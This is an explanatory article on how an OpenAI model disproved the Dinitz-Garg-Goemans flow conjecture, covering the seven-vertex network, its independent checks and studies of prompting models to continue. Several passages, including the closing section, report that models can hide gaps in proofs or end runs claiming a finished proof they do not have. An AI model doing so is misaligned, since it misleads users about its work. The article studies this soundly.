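In each of the first three rounds, the model reportedly answered that it had no valid counterexample and warned against presenting a near miss as one. Ge and colleagues likewise report that no counterexample had emerged by the end of the third round. Rybin's second and fourth prompts also fit this account, since they read like replies to answers that the model had described as incomplete.

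The warning was justified, because a near miss in this problem can be very convincing. The network with arcs A, B and C comes with demands, a fractional flow, costs and a list of eight routings, and the arithmetic is correct, so a reader who checked every line would confirm that 60 is more than 54. To find the mistake, the reader would have to go back to the arcs and check that no paths were missing, which is easy to forget when the answer already lists the paths.

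A model trained only to satisfy the request could have returned a network like this after 53 minutes. Rybin might well have posted it, and somebody would then have found the hybrid path. Instead, he learned from each answer that the problem was still open, so he had a reason to send another prompt.

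## The fourth round and the seven-vertex network

The model answered Rybin's fourth and last prompt with a complete counterexample that has seven vertices, nine arcs and three terminals. All its demands, path flows and costs are small whole numbers.

### Vertices, arcs and paths

The network has a source s, three terminals t1, t2 and t3, and three intermediate vertices u, v and w. Three free arcs, s → u, u → v and v → w, form a line that Afrasyab calls the spine. Three more free arcs lead from the spine to the terminals: v → t1, w → t2 and w → t3. The remaining three arcs, s → t1, s → t2 and u → t3, are shortcuts with a positive cost.

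Each terminal has one free path along the spine and one paid path that ends with a shortcut:

| Terminal | Demand | Free path | Paid path | Unit cost of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 15 | s → u → v → t1 | s → t1 | 2 |
| t2 | 10 | s → u → v → w → t2 | s → t2 | 3 |
| t3 | 15 | s → u → v → w → t3 | s → u → t3 | 2 |

The paid path to t3 starts on the spine, so all 15 units for t3 cross s → u whichever path they take. The paid paths to t1 and t2 avoid the spine completely.

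There are no other paths. Only one arc enters each of u, v and w, so paths that separate can meet again only at a terminal, and no arc leaves a terminal. The network therefore has no hybrid paths, which had spoiled the model's earlier candidates, and the only unsplittable routings are the eight combinations of a free or paid path for each terminal.

The network is also about as simple as the earlier theorems permit. Each terminal touches two arcs. Replacing every terminal with a direct link between its two neighbours leaves only s, u, v and w, with a link between every two of them. Afrasyab uses this four-vertex pattern to confirm that the network is planar, since one can draw the pattern as a triangle with the fourth vertex in the middle. A series-parallel network never contains this pattern, so the theorem of Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues does not apply.

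### The fractional flow and its cost

The fractional flow splits all three demands. It sends 5 units to t1 by the free path and 10 by the paid path. The corresponding amounts are 4 and 6 for t2, and 5 and 10 for t3. Since D is 15, the limit on each arc is its load plus 15.

| Arc | Fractional flow on the arc | Load | Limit | Unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s → u | 5 for t1, 4 for t2, 15 for t3 | 24 | 39 | 0 |
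| u → v | 5 for t1, 4 for t2, 5 for t3 | 14 | 29 | 0 |
| v → w | 4 for t2, 5 for t3 | 9 | 24 | 0 |
| v → t1 | 5 for t1 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| w → t2 | 4 for t2 | 4 | 19 | 0 |
| w → t3 | 5 for t3 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| s → t1 | 10 for t1 | 10 | 25 | 2 |
| s → t2 | 6 for t2 | 6 | 21 | 3 |
| u → t3 | 10 for t3 | 10 | 25 | 2 |

Only the last three arcs add to the cost, which is 2 × 10 + 3 × 6 + 2 × 10 = 58.

In their computer-checked version, Ramos and colleagues also give each arc a capacity equal to its load in this table, so the fractional flow fills every arc.

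### The eight unsplittable routings

Sending a terminal's whole demand along its paid path costs 30 (15 × 2 for t1 and t3, 10 × 3 for t2). A routing therefore costs 30 times the number of paid paths it uses. A routing that costs no more than 58 can use at most one, so at least two terminals must take their free paths.

The load limits prevent this, because every two terminals form a blocked pair:

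- If t1 and t2 both take their free paths, s → u carries 15 + 10 units for them and 15 for t3. The total is 40, and the limit is 39.
- If t1 and t3 both take theirs, u → v carries at least 15 + 15 = 30, and the limit is 29.
- If t2 and t3 both take theirs, v → w carries 10 + 15 = 25, and the limit is 24.

The table lists all eight routings, with loads above the limit in bold.

| t1 | t2 | t3 | s → u (limit 39) | u → v (limit 29) | v → w (limit 24) | Cost | Allowed? |
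|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | free | free | **40** | **40** | **25** | 0 | No |
| free | free | paid | **40** | 25 | 10 | 30 | No |
| free | paid | free | 30 | **30** | 15 | 30 | No |
| paid | free | free | 25 | 25 | **25** | 30 | No |
| free | paid | paid | 30 | 15 | 0 | 60 | Yes |
| paid | free | paid | 25 | 10 | 10 | 60 | Yes |
| paid | paid | free | 15 | 15 | 15 | 60 | Yes |
| paid | paid | paid | 15 | 0 | 0 | 90 | Yes |

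The other six arcs cannot rule out a routing. Each lies on a path to only one terminal, so its load cannot exceed the fractional load by more than that terminal's demand, which is at most 15.

The four allowed routings cost 60, 60, 60 and 90. The fractional flow costs 58, less than any of them, so the cost conjecture is false.

Each blocked pair exceeds the permitted load on its arc by only one unit. If the permitted excess were 16 instead of 15, all three pairs would be allowed and the cheapest routing would cost only 30. The network therefore disproves the conjecture for the excess Goemans proposed, but not for an excess of 16/15 of D or more.

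### Why the free paths cannot average out

The counterexample works because an allowed routing can send at most one terminal's demand along its free path, while the shares sent free in the fractional flow add up to more than one. In that flow, t1 sends 5 of its 15 units free, t2 sends 4 of its 10, and t3 sends 5 of its 15. These shares are 1/3, 2/5 and 1/3, for a total of 16/15.

In the equivalent form of the conjecture, the fractional flow would have to be a weighted average of allowed routings. The routings in which t1 travels free would then need a total weight of 1/3, those in which t2 travels free 2/5, and those in which t3 travels free 1/3. No allowed routing belongs to two of these groups, so the weights would add up to at least 16/15. The weights in an average must add up to 1, so no such average exists.

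The same count gives the cost gap. The fractional flow avoids 16/15 of a paid path, while an allowed routing avoids at most one. The difference is 1/15 of a paid path, and since a paid path costs 30, the gap is 30/15 = 2.

The problem arises only when all three terminals conflict with one another. With only t1 and t2, for example, the free shares add up to 11/15, which leaves a weight of 4/15 for a routing in which both take their paid paths. Afrasyab describes the conflicts as a triangle, with a terminal at each corner and an edge for each blocked pair. In an allowed routing, at most one terminal can take its free path.

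The made-up network with arcs A, B and C had the same triangle on its intended paths, but hybrid paths broke it. In the model's network, all the free paths start at s and follow the spine, so none of them can skip an arc on the way to a later one.

### What each choice contributes

Putting every free path on one spine creates a new difficulty, because all three terminals now send their free flow through u → v. If t1 and t3 both take their free paths, they put 30 units on this arc. To block them, the limit must be below 30, so the fractional load must be below 15. With three equal demands of 15, free shares that add up to more than 1 would make the load more than 15, and t1 and t3 would no longer form a blocked pair.

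The smaller demand of t2 solves this, because its free share of 2/5 takes only 4 units of flow. If t2 also had a demand of 15, the same share would take 6 units. The load on u → v would then rise from 14 to 16 and its limit to 31, and an allowed routing could send both t1 and t3 free. This makes the model's earlier result about equal demands concrete, since t2 can contribute a large share to the count while using little of the available load.

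The starting point of the shortcut to t3 is equally important. If it began at s, like the other two, the fractional flow would put only 14 units on s → u, where the limit would be 29. The demands of t1 and t2 total 25, so both could be routed through s → u at no cost. Starting the shortcut at u sends all of t3's demand across s → u. This raises the limit by 10, from 29 to 39, but raises the load in the routing by 15, from 25 to 40, which is one unit over the limit.

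The three unit costs also have to suit the demands. If all three shortcuts cost 2 per unit, the fractional flow would cost 52. Routing t1 by its free path and the other two by their paid paths would cost only 20 + 30 = 50, so the network would not be a counterexample. If the outer two shortcuts cost 2, the cost of s → t2 has to be more than 2½ and less than 3⅓. The only whole number in that range is 3, which makes all three paid paths cost the same.

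Changing the free flow of t1, t2 or t3 by one unit would also break the counterexample, so a search with the right network, demands and costs could still miss it. If t2 sent 5 units free instead of 4, all three spine limits would rise by one and every pair would be allowed. If it sent only 3, the fractional flow would cost 61, more than the cheapest allowed routing. For t1 or t3, one unit more would also allow at least one pair, while one unit less would make the fractional flow cost exactly 60, a tie that the conjecture permits.

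### How the model set the numbers

The model did not have to try whole numbers one by one. According to Ge and colleagues, its final answer made the two end terminals, t1 and t3, identical and then derived inequalities for the values that remained. This symmetry reduced the problem considerably. Once the largest demand is set to 1, a general choice involves two other demands and three free shares, or five unknowns in all. The symmetric version has three:

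- β, the demand of t2, which is at most 1, while t1 and t3 each have a demand of 1;
- r, the free share of t1 and also of t3;
- q, the free share of t2.

The free flows are then r for t1, βq for t2 and r for t3, and D is 1.

If t1 and t2 both travel free, the arc s → u carries 1 + β for them and 1 for t3. In the fractional flow it carries r + βq + 1, so its limit is r + βq + 2. The pair overloads the arc if 2 + β is greater than r + βq + 2, which simplifies to β(1 − q) > r.

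For t2 and t3 on v → w, the load is β + 1 and the limit is βq + r + 1. This gives the same condition as before, so one inequality blocks two pairs. For t1 and t3 on u → v, the load is 2 and the limit is 2r + βq + 1, so the load exceeds the limit if 2r + βq < 1. Finally, the three free shares must add up to more than 1, so 2r + q > 1.

The model's solution is β = 2/3, r = 1/3 and q = 2/5. Written in fifteenths, it satisfies all three conditions by the same margin:

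| Condition | What it ensures | At the model's values |
|---|---|---|
| β(1 − q) > r | t1 and t2 are a blocked pair, and so are t2 and t3 | 6/15 > 5/15 |
| 2r + βq < 1 | t1 and t3 are a blocked pair | 14/15 < 15/15 |
| 2r + q > 1 | The free shares add up to more than 1 | 16/15 > 15/15 |

Multiplying the demands and flows by 15 turns them into whole numbers. The demands become 15, 10 and 15, the free flows become 5, 4 and 5, and the remaining 10, 6 and 10 units travel by the paid paths. No smaller factor works, because the free flow of t2 is 4/15 before scaling. The margin of 1/15 in the first two conditions becomes 1, which is the amount by which each blocked pair overloads its arc.

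The inequalities also show how much freedom the model had. The first and third can both hold only if β is greater than 1/2, and the second and third only if β is less than 1, so the middle demand must be smaller than the end demands but more than half their size. For any β in that range, every r between 0 and 1/2 has a suitable q. With β = 2/3 and r = 1/3, q can be anything strictly between 1/3 and 1/2, and 2/5 is the fraction in that interval with the smallest denominator.

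Someone who already had the topology and the idea of symmetry could therefore find a counterexample with pen and paper. The many unsuccessful whole-number choices around the solution make this look harder than it is. Multiplying by a larger factor leaves more whole numbers between the same bounds.

Other values can give a slightly larger cost gap. For a given β, the sum of the free shares must be less than 4 − 2β − 1/β, which reaches a maximum of about 1.17 when β is about 0.71. If all three paid paths cost the same, the cheapest allowed routing in this symmetric family therefore always costs less than 9.4 percent more than the fractional flow. In the model's example it costs about 3.4 percent more.

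The model presented its three inequalities as sufficient, meaning that any values that satisfy them give a counterexample. It did not show that every symmetric counterexample on this network satisfies them, which Ge and colleagues proved later. They also caution that the transcript can't be used to check how rigorous the model's derivation was. This matters little for the disproof, because a reader can check the eight routings without knowing where the numbers came from.

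### The files and the missing step

The model reportedly delivered four files along with the network: a note with the proof, a program that enumerates the routings, a data file with the numbers, and the source of a write-up in LaTeX, the typesetting system most mathematicians use. The files mainly made the result easier to check and share. Even with only eight routings, the program is useful if it works out the paths from the list of arcs, since a prepared list of paths could leave some out.

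In the transcript, Ge and colleagues could follow the choice of demands and free shares after the seven-vertex network appeared, but not the step that produced the network. They suggest that repeated failures may have left this topology among a much smaller number of candidates.

Some features of the network fit that explanation. It has unequal demands, its paths cannot recombine, and its three conflicts work only together. But any counterexample this small would need these features to avoid the same failures, however the model found it. The public record does not show whether the model reasoned its way to the spine or simplified a promising pattern that one of its programs had found.

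The final answer puts costs only on the three shortcuts and gives the three paths with nonzero cost the same full cost. Ge and colleagues found no explanation for this choice in the transcript. They later proved that restricting costs to the shortcuts excludes no candidate flows on this network, because if any nonnegative costs make a given fractional flow a counterexample, then costs on the three shortcuts alone also do.

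The model could have derived the equal costs from the separation test. Each routing is a point with three coordinates, one for each terminal, where 1 means a free path and 0 a paid one. The four allowed routings are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the fractional flow is (1/3, 2/5, 1/3). The weighted averages of the four routings fill a pyramid, and the fractional flow lies just outside its slanted face, where the coordinates add up to 1. That face weights the three terminals equally, so the corresponding costs charge the same amount for each full paid path. Dividing a charge of 30 by the demands of 15, 10 and 15 gives the unit costs 2, 3 and 2.

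## How the counterexample was checked

The model's final answer included a program that enumerates the routings. But the model had written both the network and the program, so both could have contained the same mistake. By early August 2026, other people had checked the network with their own tools.

### What a checker has to confirm

The disproof works only if the list of paths is complete, the fractional flow is valid, and every routing that costs 58 or less exceeds a load limit.

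Overlooking a path would be the most serious error, because hybrid paths had already invalidated several of the model's candidates. A reader can check that no path was missed by tracing the arcs backwards from each terminal.

The fractional flow is valid if no amount is negative, every terminal receives its demand, and whatever enters an intermediate vertex also leaves it. At u, 24 units enter and 14 + 10 leave. At v, 14 enter and 5 + 9 leave, and at w, 9 enter and 4 + 5 leave. The terminals receive 10 + 5, 6 + 4 and 10 + 5 units, which match their demands of 15, 10 and 15. The demands must be met in full because a shortfall would lower the flow's cost and make the comparison with a full routing invalid.

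Only the four routings with at most one path of nonzero cost then need to be checked. The others cost at least 60, so the disproof does not depend on whether they are allowed.

### Afrasyab's program

Afrasyab copied the network into a data file and wrote a Python program to check it. The note describing this work is dated 27 July, five days after Rybin's post. The program derives all six paths from the list of arcs, so it would have found any hybrid path in the network and included it in the routings. It then tests all eight routings, and the results agree with Rybin's.

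The program calculates with exact fractions because computers normally round numbers such as 1/3, and a tiny error can matter when a load is close to its limit. This precaution is hardly necessary for Rybin's network, because all its numbers are whole and no load exactly equals its limit in any of the eight routings.

The ten-terminal network in the same note does need it. When the permitted excess reaches 79/120 of D, a much cheaper routing becomes allowed, which fills five arcs exactly to their limits. With D scaled to 1, each of these arcs has a fractional load of 41/120, so its limit is 41/120 + 79/120 = 1, and the routing puts 1 unit on it. A small rounding error could make the program reject that routing.

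Afrasyab also tested the checker for this larger network on deliberately damaged versions, including one with a conflict removed and another with an extra arc that bypassed a conflict. The checker rejected them, which is some evidence that it does not accept every input.

Anyone can rerun these checks with one command and no additional Python packages. Afrasyab therefore says the refutation comes from the network and the exact check, "not from the authority or eventual status of the announcement". This seems right, because the example is small enough that a reader who distrusts Rybin, the model and Afrasyab can write a similar program in an afternoon.

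### The proof in Isabelle

A checking program can itself have bugs, but a proof assistant leaves less room for them. Users write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and the proof assistant accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from basic rules of logic. A small core of the software, called the kernel, applies those rules. The rest of the software can search for a proof by any method, because the kernel rejects wrong steps.

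Ramos and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle and published their work in the Archive of Formal Proofs, an online collection of Isabelle proofs. Their document is dated 7 August, although the entry's web page lists 22 July, the day of Rybin's post.

The same team had checked another counterexample that month. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified an example that Levent Alpöge had announced on 20 July, after work by the AI system Claude Fable. The Jacobian conjecture concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. The page for that entry is also dated the day of the announcement, so the team may have done the work within hours, or the pages may show when the counterexamples became public. The safer date for the finished document on Rybin's network is 7 August.

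The full proof file, *Theory Dinitz_Garg_Goemans_Counterexample*, contains these main results:

| Name in the file | What it states |
|---|---|
| all_source_terminal_paths | The only paths to each terminal are its free path and its paid path |
| split_flow_feasible | The fractional flow meets every demand and fits within the arc capacities |
| split_flow_cost | The fractional flow costs 58 |
| bounded_routing_has_two_paid | Every allowed routing uses at least two paid paths |
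| bounded_unsplittable_cost | Every allowed routing costs at least 60 |
| weak_dgg_cost_conjecture_false | The conjecture fails if loads may reach x_a + D |
| strict_dgg_cost_conjecture_false | The conjecture fails if loads must stay below x_a + D |

To classify the paths, the file first defines a list of arcs as leading from one vertex to another if each arc starts where the previous one ends. The proof then works back from the terminals, which have no outgoing arcs. There are three possible lists from w, including the empty one, five from v, seven from u, and ten from s. Six of the ten end at a terminal, and these are the six paths in Rybin's network.

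For the cost bound, Isabelle compares the loads on the three spine arcs with their limits in each of the eight combinations of free and paid paths.

The last two results in the table cover the strict and non-strict versions of the conjecture. The original 1999 theorem gives an excess strictly below D, so one could argue that the cost conjecture should require this too. The non-strict version allows every routing that the strict version allows, so disproving it also disproves the strict version. In Rybin's network, both versions allow the same four routings because none of them reaches a limit exactly.

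Some versions of the problem measure the excess over an arc's capacity instead of its fractional load. In the entry, each arc's capacity equals its fractional load, so the two limits are the same and the bound of 60 holds for both.

Isabelle cannot check whether the definitions express what Goemans meant. In this file, the general definition of an instance represents a route as a label with a set of arcs attached, without reference to a graph. The two results that state the conjecture is false apply to these abstract instances, so on their own they would not exclude a collection of routes that no real network has. The classification of paths rules this out by showing that the routes in the example are exactly the paths of the seven-vertex network. Checking the formalization against the conjecture therefore requires reading the two results, the classification, and the short definitions of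 load and cost.

Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that they used AI for "proof engineering", which generally means turning an argument into steps that a proof assistant accepts. Isabelle checks each step in the same way whoever wrote it, so using AI does not weaken the proof. An error in a definition would be more serious, because Isabelle could then accept a correct proof of a theorem about the wrong problem.

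### A planar network

Afrasyab's program also confirmed that the network is planar, using the four-vertex pattern described earlier. The links that replace t1, t2 and t3 join s to v, s to w and u to w, and the other three links come from the spine. The pattern can be drawn without crossings, and putting each terminal back as a dot on its link adds no new ones.

Rybin had asked for a counterexample to the "general (non-planar) case", but the model found a planar one, which also disproves the conjecture for planar networks. A non-planar counterexample would have left that case open. To make the network non-planar, one can attach a dead end that contains no terminals and whose arcs cannot be drawn without crossings. This doesn't change the paths to the three terminals, their loads or their costs.

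The example is consistent with the theorems of Traub and colleagues for planar acyclic networks. With their allowance of 2D, which is 30 here, the spine arcs may carry 54, 44 and 39 units. If all three terminals take their zero-cost paths, the loads on these arcs are 40, 40 and 25, so the theorems allow this routing.

Their theorem without costs also limits how far an arc's load may fall below its fractional load. This lower limit is above zero only on s → u, the only arc with a fractional load above 15. The limit there is 24 − 15 = 9, and every routing puts at least 15 units on that arc. All four routings that stay within the cost conjecture's load limits therefore satisfy the theorem, but each costs more than the conjecture allows.

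Rybin's counterexample shows that planar acyclic networks sometimes need an extra load of at least 16/15 of D to keep the cost from rising, and the 2D theorem shows that 2D is always enough.

### From a possible counterexample to an accepted result

The first news reports differed in how firmly they presented the result. On 23 July, Life.ru wrote that the counterexample looked checkable by direct calculation but had not yet gone through full peer review or formal verification. A day later, the headline of Nikitas's article said that ChatGPT had refuted the conjecture, but the article's opening said the problem had "apparently" been answered.

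On 26 July, PCWPlus.hu was still reporting in its headline that ChatGPT "may have" refuted the conjecture. In the article, it called the network a possible counterexample that independent mathematicians needed to examine first.

This caution was reasonable for journalists who had only a post and a chat transcript, especially as language models can produce convincing but false proofs. But it was not a strong reason to doubt this result. Both articles acknowledged that a direct calculation could check the network, and they reported the two costs it would have to confirm. Peer review matters much more for a long proof, where any of hundreds of steps could contain a mistake.

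The later checks met the articles' main conditions. Afrasyab examined the counterexample independently in a note, and the Isabelle entry provides the formal verification that Life.ru had found missing.

Researchers in the field soon treated the matter as settled. Bérczi and colleagues work on closely related rounding problems, and two of them, Liu and Reis, had earlier posed a special case of Morell and Skutella's conjecture. The August paper by Bérczi and colleagues says that Goemans's conjecture "was disproved very recently by Rybin, assisted by AI", and cites his post on X. They list the disproof among known results, without saying that it still needs confirmation.

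The paper by Bérczi and colleagues also helps establish whether the checks addressed the right conjecture, which could not be verified in Isabelle. It states Goemans's conjecture in its non-strict form, the form that the Isabelle entry disproves.

In November, Ge and colleagues took the disproof as their starting point. They worked through the three overloaded arcs in one paragraph, remarked that the example is easy to verify by hand, and spent the rest of their article on why it works and how the model could have found it.

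## Whether telling the model to continue made the difference

The model found the counterexample only after Rybin had sent it back to the problem three times, but those prompts may not be the reason it succeeded. At least five explanations fit what happened, and each implies a different result if others try the same thing.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The model tends to stop early, and the prompts overcame this habit | A push that adds no information would turn many admissions of failure into solutions |
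| The prompts bought more computation | One unbroken run of five and a half hours, or several fresh runs of the same total length, would do about as well |
| The model learned from its failed rounds | A fourth round would succeed more often than a first round of the same length |
| The first prompt presumed that the conjecture was false | A neutral request to settle the conjecture would succeed less often |
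| Luck | Most repetitions of the same four prompts would fail |

Several of these could be true together. Ge and colleagues lean towards the third, since they credit the model with keeping "useful restrictions" from its failures. They also think a human researcher would have struggled to sustain such a broad search, which is closer to the second.

One conversation isn't enough to tell the explanations apart, because there is nothing to compare it with. Even three failures followed by a success could easily come from chance. If every round independently had a one-in-four chance of producing a counterexample, about 68 percent of conversations would reach one within four rounds, and about 11 percent would first reach one in the fourth. In that case, the earlier rounds would not have helped the later ones, and four people who each sent only the first prompt would be as likely to get a counterexample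 between them as one person who sent all four.

### Comparable results from 2026

Twelve days before Rybin's post, OpenAI released a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s. The conjecture states that in any network where no single link holds two parts together, some collection of loops covers every link exactly twice. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a version of the model that can run many agents at once, found the proof from a single prompt.

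OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* is more than ten times as long as Rybin's four prompts combined. In it, OpenAI told the model to assume that a complete proof exists and not to answer that the problem is open. Up to 64 agents were to work on different approaches, most of them without knowing which approach was currently favoured. Others were to try to refute every candidate proof. The model was to spend at least eight hours "before even thinking of returning or giving up".

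GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra needed just under one hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. It finished well before the eight-hour minimum, although that minimum may have kept it going when early attempts failed. With 64 agents running for most of an hour, the total could be more than fifty hours of agent time.

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, offered an explanation for this proof that would also fit Rybin's case. According to The Decoder, he suspects that a person would have tried the natural version of the key step, seen it fail and moved on, while the AI "keeps trying small variations". But the AI did this within one run, without anyone sending reminders. If this persistence was what mattered, a user could ask for it in the first prompt.

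Another case suggests that the choice of model can matter more than how long it works. Edgar Dobriban, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro to disprove a conjecture about false positives in large sets of statistical tests. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly disproves a 30-year-old statistics conjecture*, the older GPT-5.5 had failed on the same problem after about 20 hours with several agents. One of Rybin's later rounds, by comparison, lasted about 90 minutes. Dobriban's case is only one problem and one success, so the comparison is only suggestive.

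Persistence took much longer to produce a result for Dan Abramov, a programmer and self-described "math noob". In *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture* (Abramov, 2026), he describes spending a month of free time on a conjecture about omnific integers, the whole numbers of a system that also contains infinitely large ones. The conjecture is that whenever ab = cd, one can split a and b into factors that recombine into c and d. This is true of ordinary whole numbers. For example, 10 × 21 = 6 × 35, and both products equal 2 × 3 × 5 × 7.

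Abramov began much as Rybin did, by telling the AI to solve the problem. In one prompt he agreed that "hunting for counterexample sounds good" and told the model not to hesitate to "burn all my tokens". These first attempts failed badly. By the end of the month he had what he believes is a proof of the conjecture, written in Lean, a proof assistant. If the proof is correct, no search for a counterexample could have succeeded.

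A prompt that presumes an answer can save effort, but only if the answer is right. OpenAI correctly presumed that its conjecture was true, and Rybin correctly presumed that the Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture was false. Neither case includes a run on the same problem with a neutral prompt, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Pushing a model past an early stop

Before July, many mathematicians had found that models try to avoid open problems by citing earlier human failures, according to *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026). In the same article, Andrew Sutherland of MIT describes most of OpenAI's prompt as "scaffolding" to make the model put in the effort. *QED* (2026), which describes a proof-writing system, reports a related fault. When a step gets hard, models tend to abandon the whole plan for another, and over many attempts they switch between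 plans without finishing any.

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in November, included a rule for telling models to continue. It gave nine models 341 theorems from advanced mathematical texts, together with the textbook proofs, and asked for complete proofs in Lean. Each model could spend up to $200 on a theorem. If it reported failure before spending $20, it normally received a reply that began "You have not worked hard enough on this problem yet" and told it to keep developing the missing definitions and lemmas.

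For models run locally, the program accepted the sixth early report of failure, because repeatedly telling a stuck model to continue would achieve nothing.

The benchmark's clearest sign of early stopping comes from a comparison of Claude Opus 5 in two programs, a simple one written by Arnal and colleagues and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The model proved 20 theorems in Claude Code that it did not prove in the simple program. For 18 of these, it followed the same mathematical approach both times, but in the simple program it stopped before the proof was complete.

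So models sometimes stop before finishing a workable approach, and a push with no mathematical hint might get them further. Two things weaken the link to Rybin's conversation. His model had already worked for 53 minutes when it first answered, which doesn't look like giving up at the first obstacle. A push also always leads to more computation, so even where it works, the reproach itself may do nothing except get the model working again.

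### Continuing or starting again

If extra computation was all that mattered, Rybin could have opened a new conversation each time instead of telling the model to continue. Hasan, Jain and Samin compared these two options in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), using 57 olympiad problems and four models. They measured effort in blocks of 200,000 output tokens, which are small pieces of text. In a long run, a model alternately criticised and revised its proof for up to eight blocks.

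After each of the first seven blocks, they compared using the next block to continue the unfinished run with using it to start a new run. They counted how many fewer successes each policy would produce than choosing the better option for each problem. The table gives the average number of successes lost at each decision point, out of 171 runs per model.

| Model | Lost by always continuing | Lost by always starting again |
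|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.14 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.10 | 1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.14 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9.74 | 0.57 |

For the first three models, the two policies differ by less than one success in 171 runs. Only Muse Spark shows a clear difference, and it does better with a fresh start.

Hasan and colleagues explain the differences by dividing a proof into two steps, finding the right idea and working it out. To measure the second step, they gave each model a correct idea in at most 25 words. GPT-5.5 then completed the proof within one block in 162 of 171 runs. Opus did so in 113, rising to 153 by the eighth block. An unfinished Opus run may therefore contain a good idea that needs more time. An unfinished GPT-5.5 run probably lacks the right idea, and starting a new run is as likely to produce it as continuing the old one.

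Rybin's case looks more like the second situation. Once the seven-vertex network existed, suitable numbers followed from three short inequalities, so the hard part was finding the network. If so, a fresh conversation would have had about the same chance of success as the fourth round, unless the earlier failures had made the right idea easier to find.

Ge and colleagues suggest just that exception, and the olympiad experiment could not detect it. Hasan and colleagues assumed that the chance of finding the idea stays the same from block to block, and their test of this assumption allowed the chance to fall over time but not to rise. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was at the upper limit of the permitted range, where it would also be if the model had been learning from its failures.

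They also tested whether failed work harms a run's later attempts. They took runs that still had no valid proof after three blocks and gave them one more block, with or without the correct idea. For comparison, they gave the same idea to fresh runs.

| Model | Continued without the idea | Continued with the idea | Fresh run with the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8 of 45 | 29 of 45 | 30 of 45 |
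| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 of 48 | 20 of 48 | 20 of 48 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 1 of 71 | 17 of 71 | 34 of 71 |

Three blocks of failed work made almost no difference to how well the GPT models and Opus used a good idea, but Muse Spark did half as well after them. Continuing without a new idea rescued only 15 of the 176 runs, as the first column shows.

In a smaller experiment on programming, a model solved a larger share of exercises when it started a new conversation than when it continued the old one. In *Escalate on Failure* (2026), the model first made four quick attempts at each of 225 exercises, then four slower attempts, with reasoning, at those it had failed. When the slower attempts began in a new conversation, they solved 21 of 24 remaining exercises in one run and 17 of 23 in another, or 81 percent overall. When they continued the old conversation,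 they solved 15 of 24, 16 of 26 and 16 of 24, or 64 percent overall. The paper calls the advantage of a new conversation a "likely modest benefit", and five small runs on the same exercises can't support a much stronger claim.

*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) offers a simple model of how failed attempts left in a conversation could make later attempts less likely to succeed. In the model, a task succeeds only if every step does, and an earlier failure raises the error rate at each step. For a ten-step task, raising that rate from 5 to 10 percent would cut the chance of success from about 60 to 35 percent. The model assumes that earlier failures raise the error rate, so it isn't evidence that they do.

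There is also evidence for keeping the history. OpenAI, in *How two settings tripled our ARC AGI 3 scores*, traces GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results on a set of interactive puzzles partly to software that discarded the model's earlier reasoning and cut off its oldest moves. An agent that learns the rules of a puzzle by trying things needs to remember what it tried. The search for a counterexample was partly like this, since the model could use the result that equal demands can never work only if it remembered it.

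Difficulty seems to matter too. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) compared one uninterrupted agent with a system that branched into several agents, each with its own conversation history. The agents had to write programs and prove them correct. The branching system solved more of the moderately difficult tasks at a lower cost, but the uninterrupted agent did better on the hardest ones. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives a general reason to expect this. When a model is unlikely to solve a problem in one attempt, getting each additional success from independent attempts often takes exponentially more computation.

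Chance made very little difference to long runs when Arnal and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol attempt 72 of their theorems three times from scratch. It proved 43, 44 and 43 of them, and only 45 different theorems across all three runs. But those tasks came with a textbook proof, so the model already had the main idea. Chance probably matters more when it has to invent a network.

None of these experiments tested a model returning to an open problem after an hour or more of failure, as Rybin's model did. But they make it hard to believe that a model will succeed just because someone keeps telling it to continue. It remains plausible that a model learns from its failed attempts in a search like this one, though nobody has tested this directly.

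### The risk of a false answer

Asking repeatedly for a complete answer can also produce a wrong one, because a model that can't finish a proof can hide the gap. *QED* found that models often glossed over the hardest step of a proof with phrases such as "clearly" while explaining routine steps at length.

Hasan and colleagues' olympiad experiment measured how often one version of this problem occurred. After at least ten rounds of revision, a model could end its run early if it had twice in a row found no gap in its own proof. The number of runs that ended this way without a valid proof at any checkpoint was 38 of 171 for Muse Spark, 22 for GPT-5.4, 4 for Claude Opus 4.8 and none for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the proofs, and a panel of olympiad medallists agreed with its verdict on 48 of the 50 they checked.

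The newer GPT model did much better than the older one, and GPT-5.6 Pro is newer still. It admitted failure to Rybin three times, which fits this trend. However, the olympiad runs involved repeated self-criticism rather than an impatient user, so the rates could be higher under real pressure.

Rybin's fourth prompt pressed the model hardest. By then he had ruled out partial results, and the prompt left no obvious room for another admission of failure. The model found a genuine counterexample in that round, so the conversation doesn't show what it would have answered if it had failed. Its earlier honesty about failing is encouraging, but it came in reply to milder requests.

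OpenAI's long prompt has a similar tension. It tells the model to report the strongest result it has proved and the exact remaining gap if no proof survives checking, but a few lines later it forbids returning a partial result or a missing lemma. A model that had failed could not have obeyed both instructions. The prompt's main protection against errors was a group of agents assigned to look for them, with a list of specific mistakes to check.

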